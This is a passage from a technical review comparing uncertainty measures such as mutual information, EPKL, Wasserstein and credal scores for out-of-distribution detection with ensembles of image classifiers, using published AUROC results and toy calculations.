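A small model shows how large these effects can be. Suppose that average member entropy and disagreement are independent across ID images, and that each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. (Real entropies are never negative, so these are standardised scores.) A shift raises one or both means by 2 and leaves the variances unchanged. The sum of the two scores represents total uncertainty, which is average member entropy plus MI.

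If a score has variance σ² and the shift raises its mean by δ, then

AUROC = Φ(δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Disagreement has variance 1, so a rise of 2 gives Φ(1.41) = 0.92. The sum has variance 2, so the same rise gives only Φ(1) = 0.84.

| What the shift raises | AUROC of disagreement | AUROC of entropy | AUROC of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
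| Disagreement only | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Entropy only | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The highest figure in each of the first two rows, and the figure in the last column of the third, are the best any score can achieve for those shifts, because the likelihood ratio rises with disagreement in the first row, with entropy in the second and with the sum in the third. Adding an uninformative score lowers the figure by 0.08, while leaving out an informative one can lower it by 0.06 to 0.42. Over the three shifts, the sum averages 0.89 and disagreement 0.78. But if only the first two shifts occur, disagreement has the higher average when the disagreement-only shift makes up more than about 81% of the tests.

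The toy model is an illustration, and its figures do not estimate how real ensembles behave. Its least realistic assumption is that entropy and disagreement are independent. On the CIFAR-10 test images, Paplhám and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates of deep ensembles. If the toy model uses this correlation, the sum's AUROC falls to 0.77 when one score rises and to 0.93 when both do (third row), where it is barely better than disagreement alone. At this correlation, the best score when only disagreement rises is disagreement minus 0.77 times entropy, with an AUROC of 0.99. It flags images on which the members disagree more than expected given their entropy.

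### What epistemic measures estimate

Theory is more definite about what epistemic measures estimate. Paplhám and colleagues call it regret, which is the extra loss D(q, θ) from the previous section, incurred by predicting q when the true class probabilities are θ. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 and a two-class model predicts 0.55. The regret is 0.29 nats under log loss and 0.245 under Brier loss. It is zero under zero-one loss, because the model still picks the more likely class. For a Bayesian model, MI equals the log-loss regret averaged over the parameter settings that remain plausible after training.

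Regret depends on the true class probabilities, the model and the loss, whereas the likelihood ratio depends only on how common an input is in each of two datasets. Regret can therefore be high for a familiar kind of image that the model learned badly, and almost zero for a blurred image of a dog if the model handles blur well. It is also unclear what the true class probabilities would be for an apple shown to a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks.

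Researchers test epistemic scores on several tasks, and Paplhám and colleagues derive a different best score for each.

| Task | Decision | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction | Withhold predictions with a high expected loss | Expected loss of the prediction |
| Regret task | Withhold predictions that fall far short of the best possible one | Regret |
| OOD detection | Flag inputs from another distribution | p_ood(x)/p_id(x) |
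| Active learning | Choose the next input to label | Expected fall in the loss over all inputs after retraining |

In a second standard formulation of active learning, the aim is to learn as much as possible about the model's parameters from one new label. MI is the theoretically optimal score for that task, but the task is not OOD detection. Hofman and colleagues also argue that the measure should depend on the task. They support their choice for selective prediction with a proof, but their support for using MI in OOD detection is experimental.

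To see how much the best scores differ, Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem in which they knew the true function, the noise and the density of the training data. The function oscillated quickly in one region, training points were scarce in another, and the labels were very noisy in a third. They used each task's best score to select 20% of the inputs. The inputs selected for selective prediction were mostly in the noisy region, and those selected for OOD detection were in the region with scarce data. At most 1% of the inputs selected for either task were selected for both. For the regret task and OOD detection, the overlap was at most 35%.

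The same researchers then compared fourteen uncertainty methods on real images, including deep ensembles, dropout, a Laplace approximation and several single-pass methods. Regret is normally impossible to measure, because one label per image does not reveal the true class probabilities. The researchers therefore used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and treated the distribution of these labels as the truth. They measured how well each method's epistemic estimate ordered the test images by regret and how well it detected OOD images. The near-OOD set was CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in a hundred other classes, and four other datasets were far OOD.

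The methods' rankings on the two tasks were almost unrelated. The rank correlation between the regret task under log loss and OOD detection was 0.18 for near OOD and 0.04 for far OOD. Random variation in training does not explain this, since the regret rankings from two training runs correlated at 0.93. Deep ensembles ranked first in near-OOD detection but eighth in the regret task. SWAG, which samples weights from the later stages of training, ranked eleventh in near-OOD detection but second in the regret task.

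With only fourteen methods, the correlation of 0.18 has a rough 95% interval of −0.4 to 0.65. The correlation also depends on one outlier, NatPN, a single-pass method that came last in both tasks. Its near-OOD AUROC of 0.26 means that it usually ranked ID images above OOD ones. Without NatPN, the published ranks give correlations of −0.03 and −0.20. On another dataset, APPA-REAL, which has face photographs with several age guesses each, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. Good OOD detection is therefore weak evidence that a method estimates regret well, though on some datasets the two are correlated.

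None of this shows how MI ranks against EPKL or total uncertainty, because each method used its own networks, and some single-pass methods also used their own uncertainty formula.

### The objection to using classifiers at all

Li and colleagues go further and argue that a classifier trained only on ID data is the wrong tool for OOD detection, whichever uncertainty measure is used. The classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits an image, not whether the image comes from another distribution. It can therefore be uncertain about an ID image that is hard to label and confident in a wrong label for an OOD image.

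They show both failures. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a network's uncertainty about them is justifiably high even though they are ID. When they compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes, the usual confidence scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. To show the opposite failure, they trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks and tested it on images of dogs. It classified many dogs as trucks, as confidently as it classified real trucks, because separating the two vehicles did not require learning any feature that distinguishes a truck from a dog.

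Knowledge of the OOD data helps detection, but the benefit does not carry over to other shifts. In one experiment, a network was trained on keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "OOD", whose examples were cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as OOD but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the ID classes. This result follows from the likelihood-ratio argument if the detector has learned the wrong p_ood.

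Most of these experiments use single networks, but Li and colleagues argue that disagreement within an ensemble might also fail to identify OOD inputs such as the dogs. In their thought experiment, a Bayesian model given ever more ID data would become certain of its parameters. Its epistemic uncertainty would then vanish everywhere, including on apples, even though apples would still be OOD. They also trained a Bayesian last layer on fixed image features to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the plausible parameter settings became more similar and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

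A score that measures something other than the likelihood ratio can still put most images in the right order, which is all that a high AUROC requires. In experiments by Paplhám and colleagues, the epistemic estimate of a five-member deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.90 for near OOD and 0.93 for far OOD. Li and colleagues accept that such methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, but object that nothing guarantees it.

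The argument from growing data also overlooks the difference between the size of a score and its order. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Frequentist Validity of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimators*, prove that for a training set of n examples and under standard conditions,

MI ≈ (1/2n) Σₖ σₖ²/pₖ.

Here pₖ is the probability the true model assigns to class k, and σₖ²/n is approximately the variance of the fitted model's probability for that class. Doubling n halves MI for both the apple and the dog, so their order and the AUROC stay the same, however close to zero both values are.

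Total uncertainty, by contrast, reduces to the average member entropy as its epistemic part vanishes, and the ensemble then does no better than a single network. In their last-layer experiment, Li and colleagues mapped the highest class probability of the averaged prediction, which also approaches that of a single network as the parameter settings converge. The decline they observed therefore need not extend to MI.

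The theorem behind this reply assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities and that the data determine a single set of parameters, which is rarely true of large neural networks. Deep ensembles are also not samples from a Bayesian model. Their members share the same training data and differ only in random choices such as the initial weights. Jain and Bates report that this training randomness accounts for most of the epistemic uncertainty in their experiments, but the theorem does not establish how that randomness changes as the amount of data grows.

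The reply also doesn't help with images on which all members confidently agree. If every member confidently classifies the dog as a truck, MI, EPKL and total uncertainty are all low. Paplhám and colleagues found a case in which the predictions lost information that the networks' features contained. They trained age estimators on top of a fixed backbone, a network already trained to estimate age, and tested them on drawings, dolls and animals, which have no human age. The fourteen methods reached AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.675, while a linear classifier on the backbone's features reached 0.98. That classifier was trained on examples of the OOD images, and part of its success came from differences in style between the two image sources, since it also separated ordinary face photographs in one source from those in the other at 0.94. Even so, a score that uses the features directly may help more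 in such cases than a better formula for combining the members' predictions.

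## Which epistemic measure wins when the ensemble is held fixed?

The best measure depends on which ones are compared. MI came first in every test in a study that compared it only with the squared-difference and zero-one measures. In a second study, it usually ranked behind the Wasserstein and generalized Hartley measures, and in a third it ranked slightly behind a new measure that sums each class's contribution. Each team computed all its measures from the same ensemble members' predictions.

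### MI against the squared-difference and zero-one measures

Hofman and colleagues trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They produced ensemble members in three ways: by training five networks independently, by applying dropout before the last layer of one network, and by fitting a Laplace approximation to the last layer. For dropout and the Laplace approximation, they drew 20 predictions per image. The OOD images came from CIFAR-100, Places365 (photographs of scenes), and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The AUROCs below are averages over three runs, each with new networks and a new random sample of 10,000 images per dataset.

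| OOD data | Members | MI | Squared difference | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| CIFAR-100 | Laplace | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.808 |
| Places365 | Deep ensemble | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| Places365 | Dropout | 0.837 | 0.828 | 0.714 |
| Places365 | Laplace | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.825 |
| SVHN | Deep ensemble | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
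| SVHN | Dropout | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.701 |
| SVHN | Laplace | 0.865 | 0.856 | 0.826 |

The measures rank in the same order in all nine rows, but the margins differ. MI leads the squared-difference measure by only 0.004 to 0.013. Its lead over the zero-one measure is about 0.13 with dropout, 0.10 with deep ensembles and 0.04 with the Laplace approximation.

The zero-one measure does poorly partly because it gives a score of zero to every image on which the members agree about the top class, and AUROC counts a tied pair as half right. If 90% of the ID images and 45% of the OOD images score zero, the AUROC would be only about 0.75 even if all the remaining OOD images scored higher than every ID image. The size of this effect depends on how often the members choose different classes, which depends on how the researchers produced them.

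Hofman and colleagues repeated the test with two larger classification problems. They used EfficientNetV2-S, a convolutional network, for ImageNet and a vision transformer for Food101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes. Both networks were already trained, and the comparison included no deep ensembles. In the next table, the first figure in each cell is for dropout and the second is for the Laplace approximation. ImageNet-O contains images of classes not in the ImageNet training set.

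| ID data | OOD data | MI | Squared difference | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.711 / 0.789 | 0.688 / 0.713 | 0.550 / 0.678 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.876 / 0.935 | 0.753 / 0.892 | 0.721 / 0.894 |
| ImageNet | Places365 | 0.809 / 0.811 | 0.744 / 0.732 | 0.671 / 0.780 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 0.969 / 0.994 | 0.580 / 0.956 | 0.857 / 0.983 |
| Food101 | CIFAR-100 | 0.990 / 0.998 | 0.802 / 0.996 | 0.921 / 0.997 |
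| Food101 | Places365 | 0.987 / 0.996 | 0.803 / 0.993 | 0.917 / 0.994 |
| Food101 | SVHN | 0.971 / 0.999 | 0.785 / 0.995 | 0.934 / 0.996 |

MI again ranks first in all 14 comparisons, for a total of 23 out of 23. The order of the other two measures differs from the order on CIFAR-10. The zero-one measure beats the squared-difference measure in 10 of the 14 comparisons, including by 0.28 with dropout on ImageNet and SVHN.

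The number of classes may explain why the squared-difference measure does so badly there. Suppose two members of an ImageNet ensemble each spread their probability evenly over 100 classes, with no class in common. They disagree strongly, and MI is 0.69 nats. But every probability is within 0.005 of the mean, so the squared-difference measure is only 0.005. Two members that give (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) to the same two classes almost agree, and their MI is 0.005 nats, but their squared-difference score is also 0.005. If unfamiliar images often produce the first pattern and familiar ones the second, only MI can separate them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because with the Laplace approximation on Food101, which has 101 classes, the two measures are at most 0.004 apart.

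Hofman and colleagues offer a different explanation for MI's success, that log loss penalises overconfident predictions, but they did not test it separately. They also caution that the result shows only that MI is sensitive to the kinds of unfamiliarity in these benchmarks. The 23 comparisons come from seven combinations of training data and ensemble construction, so they are less varied than they may appear. An earlier paper on proper scoring rules by Hofman and colleagues reached the same conclusion about MI, but it is not independent confirmation because it has the same three authors and largely the same argument. In that paper, they credit Kotelevskii and colleagues with independently developing a similar family of measures. They later cited that team's work as further evidence that a measure's performance changes with the task.

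### The Wasserstein and credal measures

MI did much worse against a different set of rivals. Wang and colleagues compared it with the squared-difference and Wasserstein measures and with three credal measures, which use the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class. They produced members in six ways:

- deep ensembles with five members
- dropout with ten passes
- variational inference, which learns a bell-shaped distribution over the weights, with ten samples
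- batch, masked and packed ensembles, which save compute by sharing parts of one network, with four members each.

They trained each of the six constructions ten times on every training set. Besides three standard image datasets, they used SeaShip, which has photographs of six types of ship. Its two OOD counterparts are SeaShip-O, which contains ships from other datasets, and SeaShip-C, which contains SeaShip images altered by effects such as noise, frost, fog or raindrops. Fashion-MNIST has small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives the AUROC averaged over all six constructions and ten runs.

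| ID data | OOD data | MI | Squared difference | Wasserstein | Generalized Hartley | Entropy difference | Maximum mean imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaShip | SeaShip-O | 0.869 | 0.866 | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.852 | 0.877 |
| SeaShip | SeaShip-C | 0.825 | 0.830 | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.793 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.766 | 0.769 | 0.817 | 0.830 | 0.780 | 0.804 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.864 | 0.847 | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.874 | 0.863 |
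| Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | 0.915 | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.941 | 0.922 | 0.927 |
| Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 0.907 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.909 |
| SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | 0.970 | 0.957 | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.967 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.965 | 0.973 |

The generalized Hartley measure has the highest average in seven of the eight dataset pairings, and the entropy difference has the highest in the eighth. MI ranks between joint second and last. Its worst result is on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where it trails the generalized Hartley measure by 0.065.

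The Wasserstein measure matches or beats MI on average in every pairing, but the result is less one-sided when we look at the constructions separately. For each construction, Wang and colleagues tested whether one measure beat another consistently over the ten runs, then subtracted each measure's losses from its wins. By this score, the Wasserstein measure was clearly ahead of MI in five pairings. The two were level in the pairings with SVHN as ID data. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, MI was slightly ahead, although its average AUROC is lower.

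Wang and colleagues suggest that the Wasserstein measure does well because it is based directly on how far the members' predictions lie from a common centre. They attribute the generalized Hartley measure's success to its use of the whole structure of the credal set. By contrast, with two classes, the entropy difference gives the same score to every set that contains both the even prediction (0.5, 0.5) and complete certainty about one class, however far the set extends towards the other class. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments compared whole measures and did not test which property made the difference.

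The generalized Hartley measure is impractical for problems with many classes, and none of the tests had more than ten classes. We therefore do not know how it would compare with MI on ImageNet, where MI had some of its largest leads over the squared-difference measure. Maximum mean imprecision has an upper bound that is quick to compute, but the measure itself beat MI in only five of the eight pairings.

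The results for the credal measures also apply only to intervals taken from the members' extremes. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, build a credal set from a single network instead. They weight each training example by how similar its internal features are to those of the new input, and the set grows as the total weight falls. An image unlike any training example therefore gets wide intervals even if an ensemble's members would agree on it. The AUROC of a generalized Hartley score computed from these intervals could differ considerably from the figures above.

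### Two studies of the same dataset pairing

Hofman et al. and Wang et al. both tested CIFAR-10 against SVHN with ResNet-18 networks and included five-member deep ensembles and dropout. The results differ more between the two studies than between the uncertainty formulas.

| Members | Study | MI | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Hofman and colleagues | 0.872 | 0.868 |
| Deep ensemble | Wang and colleagues | 0.782 | 0.781 |
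| Dropout | Hofman and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.830 |
| Dropout | Wang and colleagues | 0.729 | 0.744 |

The same formula, applied to the same kind of ensemble on the same dataset pairing, gave an AUROC of 0.87 in one study and 0.78 in the other. Wang and colleagues used a different optimiser and enlarged the images to 224 by 224 pixels, and either could have contributed to the gap. The ranking also reverses in the dropout rows, where MI leads by 0.005 in the first study and trails by 0.015 in the second.

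The difference also matters for the Wasserstein measure, which beat MI by 0.05 on this pairing in Wang and colleagues' deep ensembles. Those ensembles were much worse at detecting SVHN. Hofman and colleagues did not compute the Wasserstein measure, so we cannot tell whether it would also have beaten MI on their stronger detectors.

### A measure built from class contributions

The third comparison starts from the second section's approximation of MI, ½ Σₖ vₖ/p̄ₖ, where vₖ and p̄ₖ are the variance and mean of the members' probabilities for class k. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) uses each term as a measure of uncertainty about one class, to show, for instance, whether the uncertainty in a diagnosis concerns a harmless condition or a dangerous one. For OOD detection, the paper adds up the terms for all classes. This per-class sum stays close to MI when the members'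 predictions are similar but can differ from it otherwise.

They tested the sum on two dataset pairings. The first uses Fashion-MNIST as ID data and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, as OOD data. The second uses hospital records from MIMIC-III. The network predicts from 44 measurements whether a patient in intensive care will die, and the OOD inputs are records of newborns. The ensemble members were networks sampled from a learned distribution over weights, 50 for the images and 512 for the patients. The results are averages over five training runs, except in the last row, where Toure and Stephens repeated the hospital test with a deep ensemble.

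| ID and OOD data | Members | MI | Squared difference | Per-class sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST | Weight samples | 0.724 | 0.710 | 0.735 |
| Intensive care, newborns | Weight samples | 0.802 | 0.778 | 0.815 |
| Intensive care, newborns | Deep ensemble | 0.752 | 0.750 | 0.753 |

The per-class sum is first in each row, but its lead over MI falls from 0.013 to 0.001 when the members for the hospital test come from a deep ensemble. Even the larger lead is uncertain, because the sum's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.017 across the five runs. Toure and Stephens present the experiment as a comparison on these particular shifts and do not claim that any of the measures detects OOD inputs reliably in general.

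Their results also show why a detector should not be judged by its average scores. With weight samples on the hospital data, the average squared-difference score was 1.71 times as high for newborns as for ID patients. This was the largest ratio of the three measures, but the squared-difference measure still had the lowest AUROC. A few very high scores can raise an average considerably while changing the order of only a few pairs.

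The terms for individual classes worked less well than their sum. On Fashion-MNIST, the single-class AUROCs ranged from 0.537 for ankle boots to 0.683 for bags, compared with 0.735 for the sum. On the hospital data, the term for death alone reached 0.740, while the sum reached 0.815. The newborns mostly changed the term for survival, which a doctor worried about missed deaths might have ignored. The sum is therefore the better choice for someone who does not know in advance which classes a shift will affect.

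The sum may be less suitable for problems with many classes. Dividing by p̄ₖ gives great weight to classes with tiny probabilities, and the sum contains more such terms as the number of classes grows. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-100, Toure and Stephens found that the sum exceeded MI by 17% with weight samples and by 89% with dropout. Higher scores don't necessarily make the sum a worse detector, since AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. However, their OOD tests had at most ten classes, so they didn't test how well the sum detects OOD inputs when there are more.

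### Two rivals that depart from MI in opposite directions

The Wasserstein measure and the per-class sum both beat MI in their own studies, but they correct different weaknesses. Two invented inputs to a ten-member, two-class ensemble show the difference. On the first, nine members give one class a probability of 0.01 and the tenth gives it 0.5. On the second, five members give the class 0.3 and the other five give it 0.7.

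| Input | MI | Per-class sum | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dissenting member | 0.104 | 0.195 | 0.049 |
| Even split | 0.082 | 0.080 | 0.200 |

MI is slightly higher for the first input. The per-class sum is also higher for the first input, but by more than a factor of two. The Wasserstein measure, which is less sensitive to one outlying member, is much higher for the second input, the even split.

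When a single ensemble member gives substantial probability to a class the others almost exclude, this is therefore strong evidence of unfamiliarity under one measure and weak evidence under the other. Which measure is right depends on the images. Toure and Stephens found some support for their view on Fashion-MNIST, where the members' disagreement was more lopsided on OOD images than on ID ones for all ten classes. In the hospital data, this held for survival but not for death. Neither team computed the other's measure, so each measure might still lose to MI on the other team's data.

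### Who won, and against whom

The table below lists each winner and the measures it beat. MI won in the first two rows, so the margin there is its lead over the runner-up. In the other rows, the margin is the winner's lead over MI.

| Study and ID data | Measures compared | Highest AUROC | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofman and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | MI, squared difference, zero-one | MI in 9 of 9 tests | 0.004 to 0.013 |
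| Hofman and colleagues, ImageNet and Food101 | The same three | MI in 14 of 14 | 0.001 to 0.123 |
| Wang and colleagues, four image datasets | MI, squared difference, Wasserstein, three credal measures | Generalized Hartley in 7 of 8, entropy difference in 1 | 0.004 to 0.065 |
| Toure and Stephens, weight samples | MI, squared difference, per-class sum | Per-class sum in 2 of 2 | 0.011 and 0.013 |
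| Toure and Stephens, deep ensemble | The same three | Per-class sum in 1 of 1 | 0.001 |

MI and the squared-difference measure are the only two measures that appear in every row. MI has the higher AUROC in 32 of 34 results: all 23 of Hofman and colleagues' comparisons, six of the eight averages from Wang and colleagues, and all three tests by Toure and Stephens. This is the best-supported result about any pair of epistemic measures in these studies. The evidence that the Wasserstein and generalized Hartley measures beat MI covers a fairly broad range of ensemble constructions, but it comes from a single team and from problems with few classes.

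An earlier study by Sale and colleagues (2024) found that the squared-difference measure performed about as well as MI. The small margins on CIFAR-10 fit that finding, but the large ones on ImageNet suggest that it would not hold for every dataset.

### Do margins under 0.01 matter?

Many of these leads are smaller than 0.01, which means that out of 100 random pairs of one ID and one OOD image, the leading measure ranks on average less than one more pair correctly.

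A lead smaller than the standard deviation across runs can still be real. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, MI beat the squared-difference measure by 0.004 in Hofman and colleagues' deep ensembles, while the AUROC of each measure had a standard deviation of 0.005 across runs. A run with poor members lowers both AUROCs, so the difference between them could keep its sign even as each one varies. Averages and standard deviations alone don't show whether it does. Wang and colleagues' repeated runs show that small differences can be consistent. With SVHN as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the generalized Hartley measure led MI by 0.004 on average, but their tests favoured it over every other measure for all six constructions.

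MI and the squared-difference measure take about the same amount of computation, so MI's small lead is a slight reason to choose it for a ten-class problem with a deep ensemble. The same lead would hardly justify using the generalized Hartley measure, which takes far more computation. Better ensemble members help more than any of these small changes of formula. In Hofman and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, replacing dropout with a deep ensemble raised MI's AUROC by 0.031, about four times its lead over the squared-difference measure.

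Margins this small are poor evidence for a general ranking, even when they are consistent within one experiment. The networks in the two studies of CIFAR-10 and SVHN differed enough to change the result for the same formula by 0.09 and to reverse the order of two measures with dropout. MI's lead of 0.1 over the squared-difference measure with dropout on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 is harder to dismiss, although it too comes from a single pretrained network.

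### The missing comparison of MI, EPKL and EPJS

All three studies leave out RMI, EPKL and EPJS, the measures closest to MI. EPKL did best in the results for Shifts, a 2021 benchmark of real-world distribution shifts. Schweighofer and colleagues' grid includes MI and EPKL but not EPJS. None of these comparisons therefore ranks MI, EPKL and EPJS on the same ensemble members, and the preference for EPJS as a stable alternative to EPKL rests mainly on its formula.

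The mathematics gives some idea of what a joint test would find. When the members' predictions are close together, all three measures are approximately multiples of the same quantity:

- EPKL ≈ Σₖ vₖ/p̄ₖ
- MI ≈ ½ Σₖ vₖ/p̄ₖ
- EPJS ≈ ¼ Σₖ vₖ/p̄ₖ

The factors 1, ½ and ¼ do not affect the ranking, so the three measures order such inputs almost identically. Their AUROCs can differ clearly only if many images produce strong disagreement or probabilities near zero. In Toure and Stephens' experiments, the per-class sum led MI by about 0.01 with weight samples and by 0.001 with a deep ensemble. Because the per-class sum is the same quantity as the approximation for MI, these small differences show the effect of the terms the approximation leaves out.

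These figures cannot replace a test of EPKL, because the per-class sum has an upper limit (½ for two classes) and EPKL does not. EPKL's AUROC could therefore be much more than 0.01 above or below MI's.

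## Do epistemic measures beat total uncertainty?

Epistemic measures do not beat total uncertainty in most published tests on image benchmarks. Total uncertainty usually detects OOD images better than MI does, even though it is also high for familiar images that are hard to classify. This holds for deep ensembles on both small images and ImageNet photographs, and for Bayesian networks with hundreds of sampled members. The exceptions mostly involve ID images that are hard for the networks to classify, or OOD images that individual members classify confidently.

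### The case for disagreement

Suppose two ensemble members are given a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9, and each assigns both classes a probability of 0.5. Total uncertainty is 0.69 nats and MI is zero. For a picture of a shirt, one member assigns the classes 4 and 9 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other assigns them 0.6 and 0.4. Total uncertainty is then 0.56 nats and MI is 0.06. Total uncertainty ranks the familiar digit above the unfamiliar shirt, while MI correctly ranks the shirt higher.

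Raina (2025) uses this argument in *Logit Disagreement* to explain why researchers expect epistemic measures to do better. The paper's example is DirtyMNIST, a dataset by Mukhoti and colleagues that combines MNIST digits with an equal share of computer-generated ambiguous ones. Networks trained on DirtyMNIST are uncertain about many of its digits, so their entropy does not separate the digits well from the clothes in Fashion-MNIST. This example shows that entropy can fail on ambiguous ID data, but it doesn't test whether MI would succeed.

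### Sixteen dataset pairings

Schweighofer and colleagues ran the broadest test of the expectation, posted in 2024 and published in revised form in 2025. They trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes, with images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels). For each ensemble, the test images from its own dataset were ID, and those from the other three datasets and LSUN were OOD, which gave 16 ID-OOD pairings in total. They computed all the measures in their grid from the same ensemble members and repeated the experiment five times.

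The entropy of the mean prediction and the larger total that adds RMI to it performed best on average across the 16 pairings. Schweighofer and colleagues report that the total and aleatoric measures did better than the epistemic ones, which include MI, RMI and EPKL. An epistemic measure came first in only one pairing, Tiny-ImageNet against SVHN. The measures ranked in the same order with FPR@95 or the area under the precision-recall curve instead of AUROC.

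They also trained ensembles with two other architectures, DenseNet-169 and RegNet-Y 800MF. With these, the average member entropy did best, ahead of total uncertainty. Total uncertainty is the average member entropy plus MI, so adding MI made detection slightly worse on average. The general pattern was the same for all three architectures.

The OOD results are bar charts without printed values, so the overall level of performance is easier to read than the exact margins. In the charts from Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), the deep-ensemble averages for all measures lie between about 0.80 and 0.88. Scores vary much more across dataset pairings than across measures. With SVHN as ID data, every measure reached at least about 0.9, while none reached 0.7 at distinguishing Tiny-ImageNet from CIFAR-10.

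The study reports exact figures for MI and EPKL only in selective prediction, where a classifier withholds its least certain predictions. When the ensemble predicted with its mean, the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of images kept was 0.902 for total uncertainty, 0.901 for MI and 0.898 for EPKL. These figures reflect errors on familiar images, so they are not evidence of how MI and EPKL compare in OOD detection.

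The 16 pairings are also not 16 independent tests, since they reuse four ID datasets. The 2024 appendix appears to repeat the CIFAR-10 charts where the CIFAR-100 charts should be, which would leave 12 pairings documented in that version. Even so, a single exception among 16 is hard to reconcile with the idea that disagreement is generally the better signal.

### An earlier result on ImageNet

MI had already done badly on larger photographs. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guoxuan Xia and Christos-Savvas Bouganis trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine OOD datasets, ranging from similar ImageNet classes to medical images and random noise. The table gives AUROCs for four of the datasets and the mean over all nine. The first column of results is the average for the five individual networks.

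| OOD data | Entropy of a single network | Total uncertainty | Average member entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar ImageNet classes | 0.782 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.779 |
| Caltech-45 (objects) | 0.861 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.838 |
| OpenImage-O (everyday photographs) | 0.862 | 0.881 | 0.883 | 0.835 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.820 |
| Mean of all nine datasets | 0.860 | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.835 |

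On average, disagreement among five networks, measured by mutual information (MI), detected OOD images less well than the entropy of one network. Among the four datasets in the table, the gap was largest on iNaturalist, where FPR@95 was 90% for MI and 59% for a single network's entropy.

The ensemble was still useful, because the average entropy of its members had a higher AUROC than the entropy of a single network. Xia and Bouganis explain that each network's entropy is itself an OOD detector, and that the five detectors make mistakes on different images. Averaging their scores cancels some of the mistakes, just as averaging class probabilities improves ordinary classification. This explanation does not rely on disagreement between the networks being a sign that an image is unfamiliar.

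MI did best on one dataset, ImageNet-O. This dataset consists of OOD images selected because a trained network classified them with high confidence, and therefore with low entropy. Ensemble members can disagree strongly about such images because each member is confident.

### Measuring disagreement before the softmax

MI might do badly because it measures disagreement in the wrong place. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

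pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Large differences between members' logits can disappear in this step. If one member of a two-class ensemble has logits of 10 and 0 and another has 20 and 0, both give the first class a probability above 0.9999, so MI is almost zero.

Raina therefore compares the logits directly. The score uses each member's logit for the class that the mean prediction favours, and replaces any logit that is not positive with a tiny constant. If zₘ is the result for member m, the score is

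D = (Σₘ zₘ)² / Σₘ zₘ².

D equals the number of members when all the logits are the same, and approaches 1 when one logit is much larger than the rest. A low D therefore indicates an OOD input. For the logits 10 and 20, D is 900/500, or 1.8, compared with a maximum of 2.

The experiments used a LeNet-5 for MNIST and a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10, both Bayesian networks trained by variational inference. Raina drew 500 members from each network's learned distribution over weights and compared 5,000 ID images with 5,000 images from each OOD dataset. For CIFAR-10, Raina also multiplied the standard deviations of the last layer's weights by 100 to make the members vary more. In the table, "missed" is the share of OOD images that a detector fails to flag when its threshold accepts 95% of the ID images.

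| ID data | OOD data | AUROC: total | AUROC: MI | AUROC: D | Missed: total | Missed: MI | Missed: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.988 | 0.958 | 0.981 | 6.0% | 28.6% | 8.7% |
| MNIST | Omniglot (characters from 50 alphabets) | 0.998 | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.5% | 18.5% | 1.3% |
| MNIST | KMNIST | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.978 | 15.6% | 15.0% | 11.7% |
| MNIST | notMNIST (letters in various fonts) | 0.960 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 22.1% | 24.8% | 22.4% |
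| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.967 | 0.948 | 0.968 | 21.6% | 33.6% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.903 | 0.898 | 0.898 | 50.7% | 53.5% | 44.4% |
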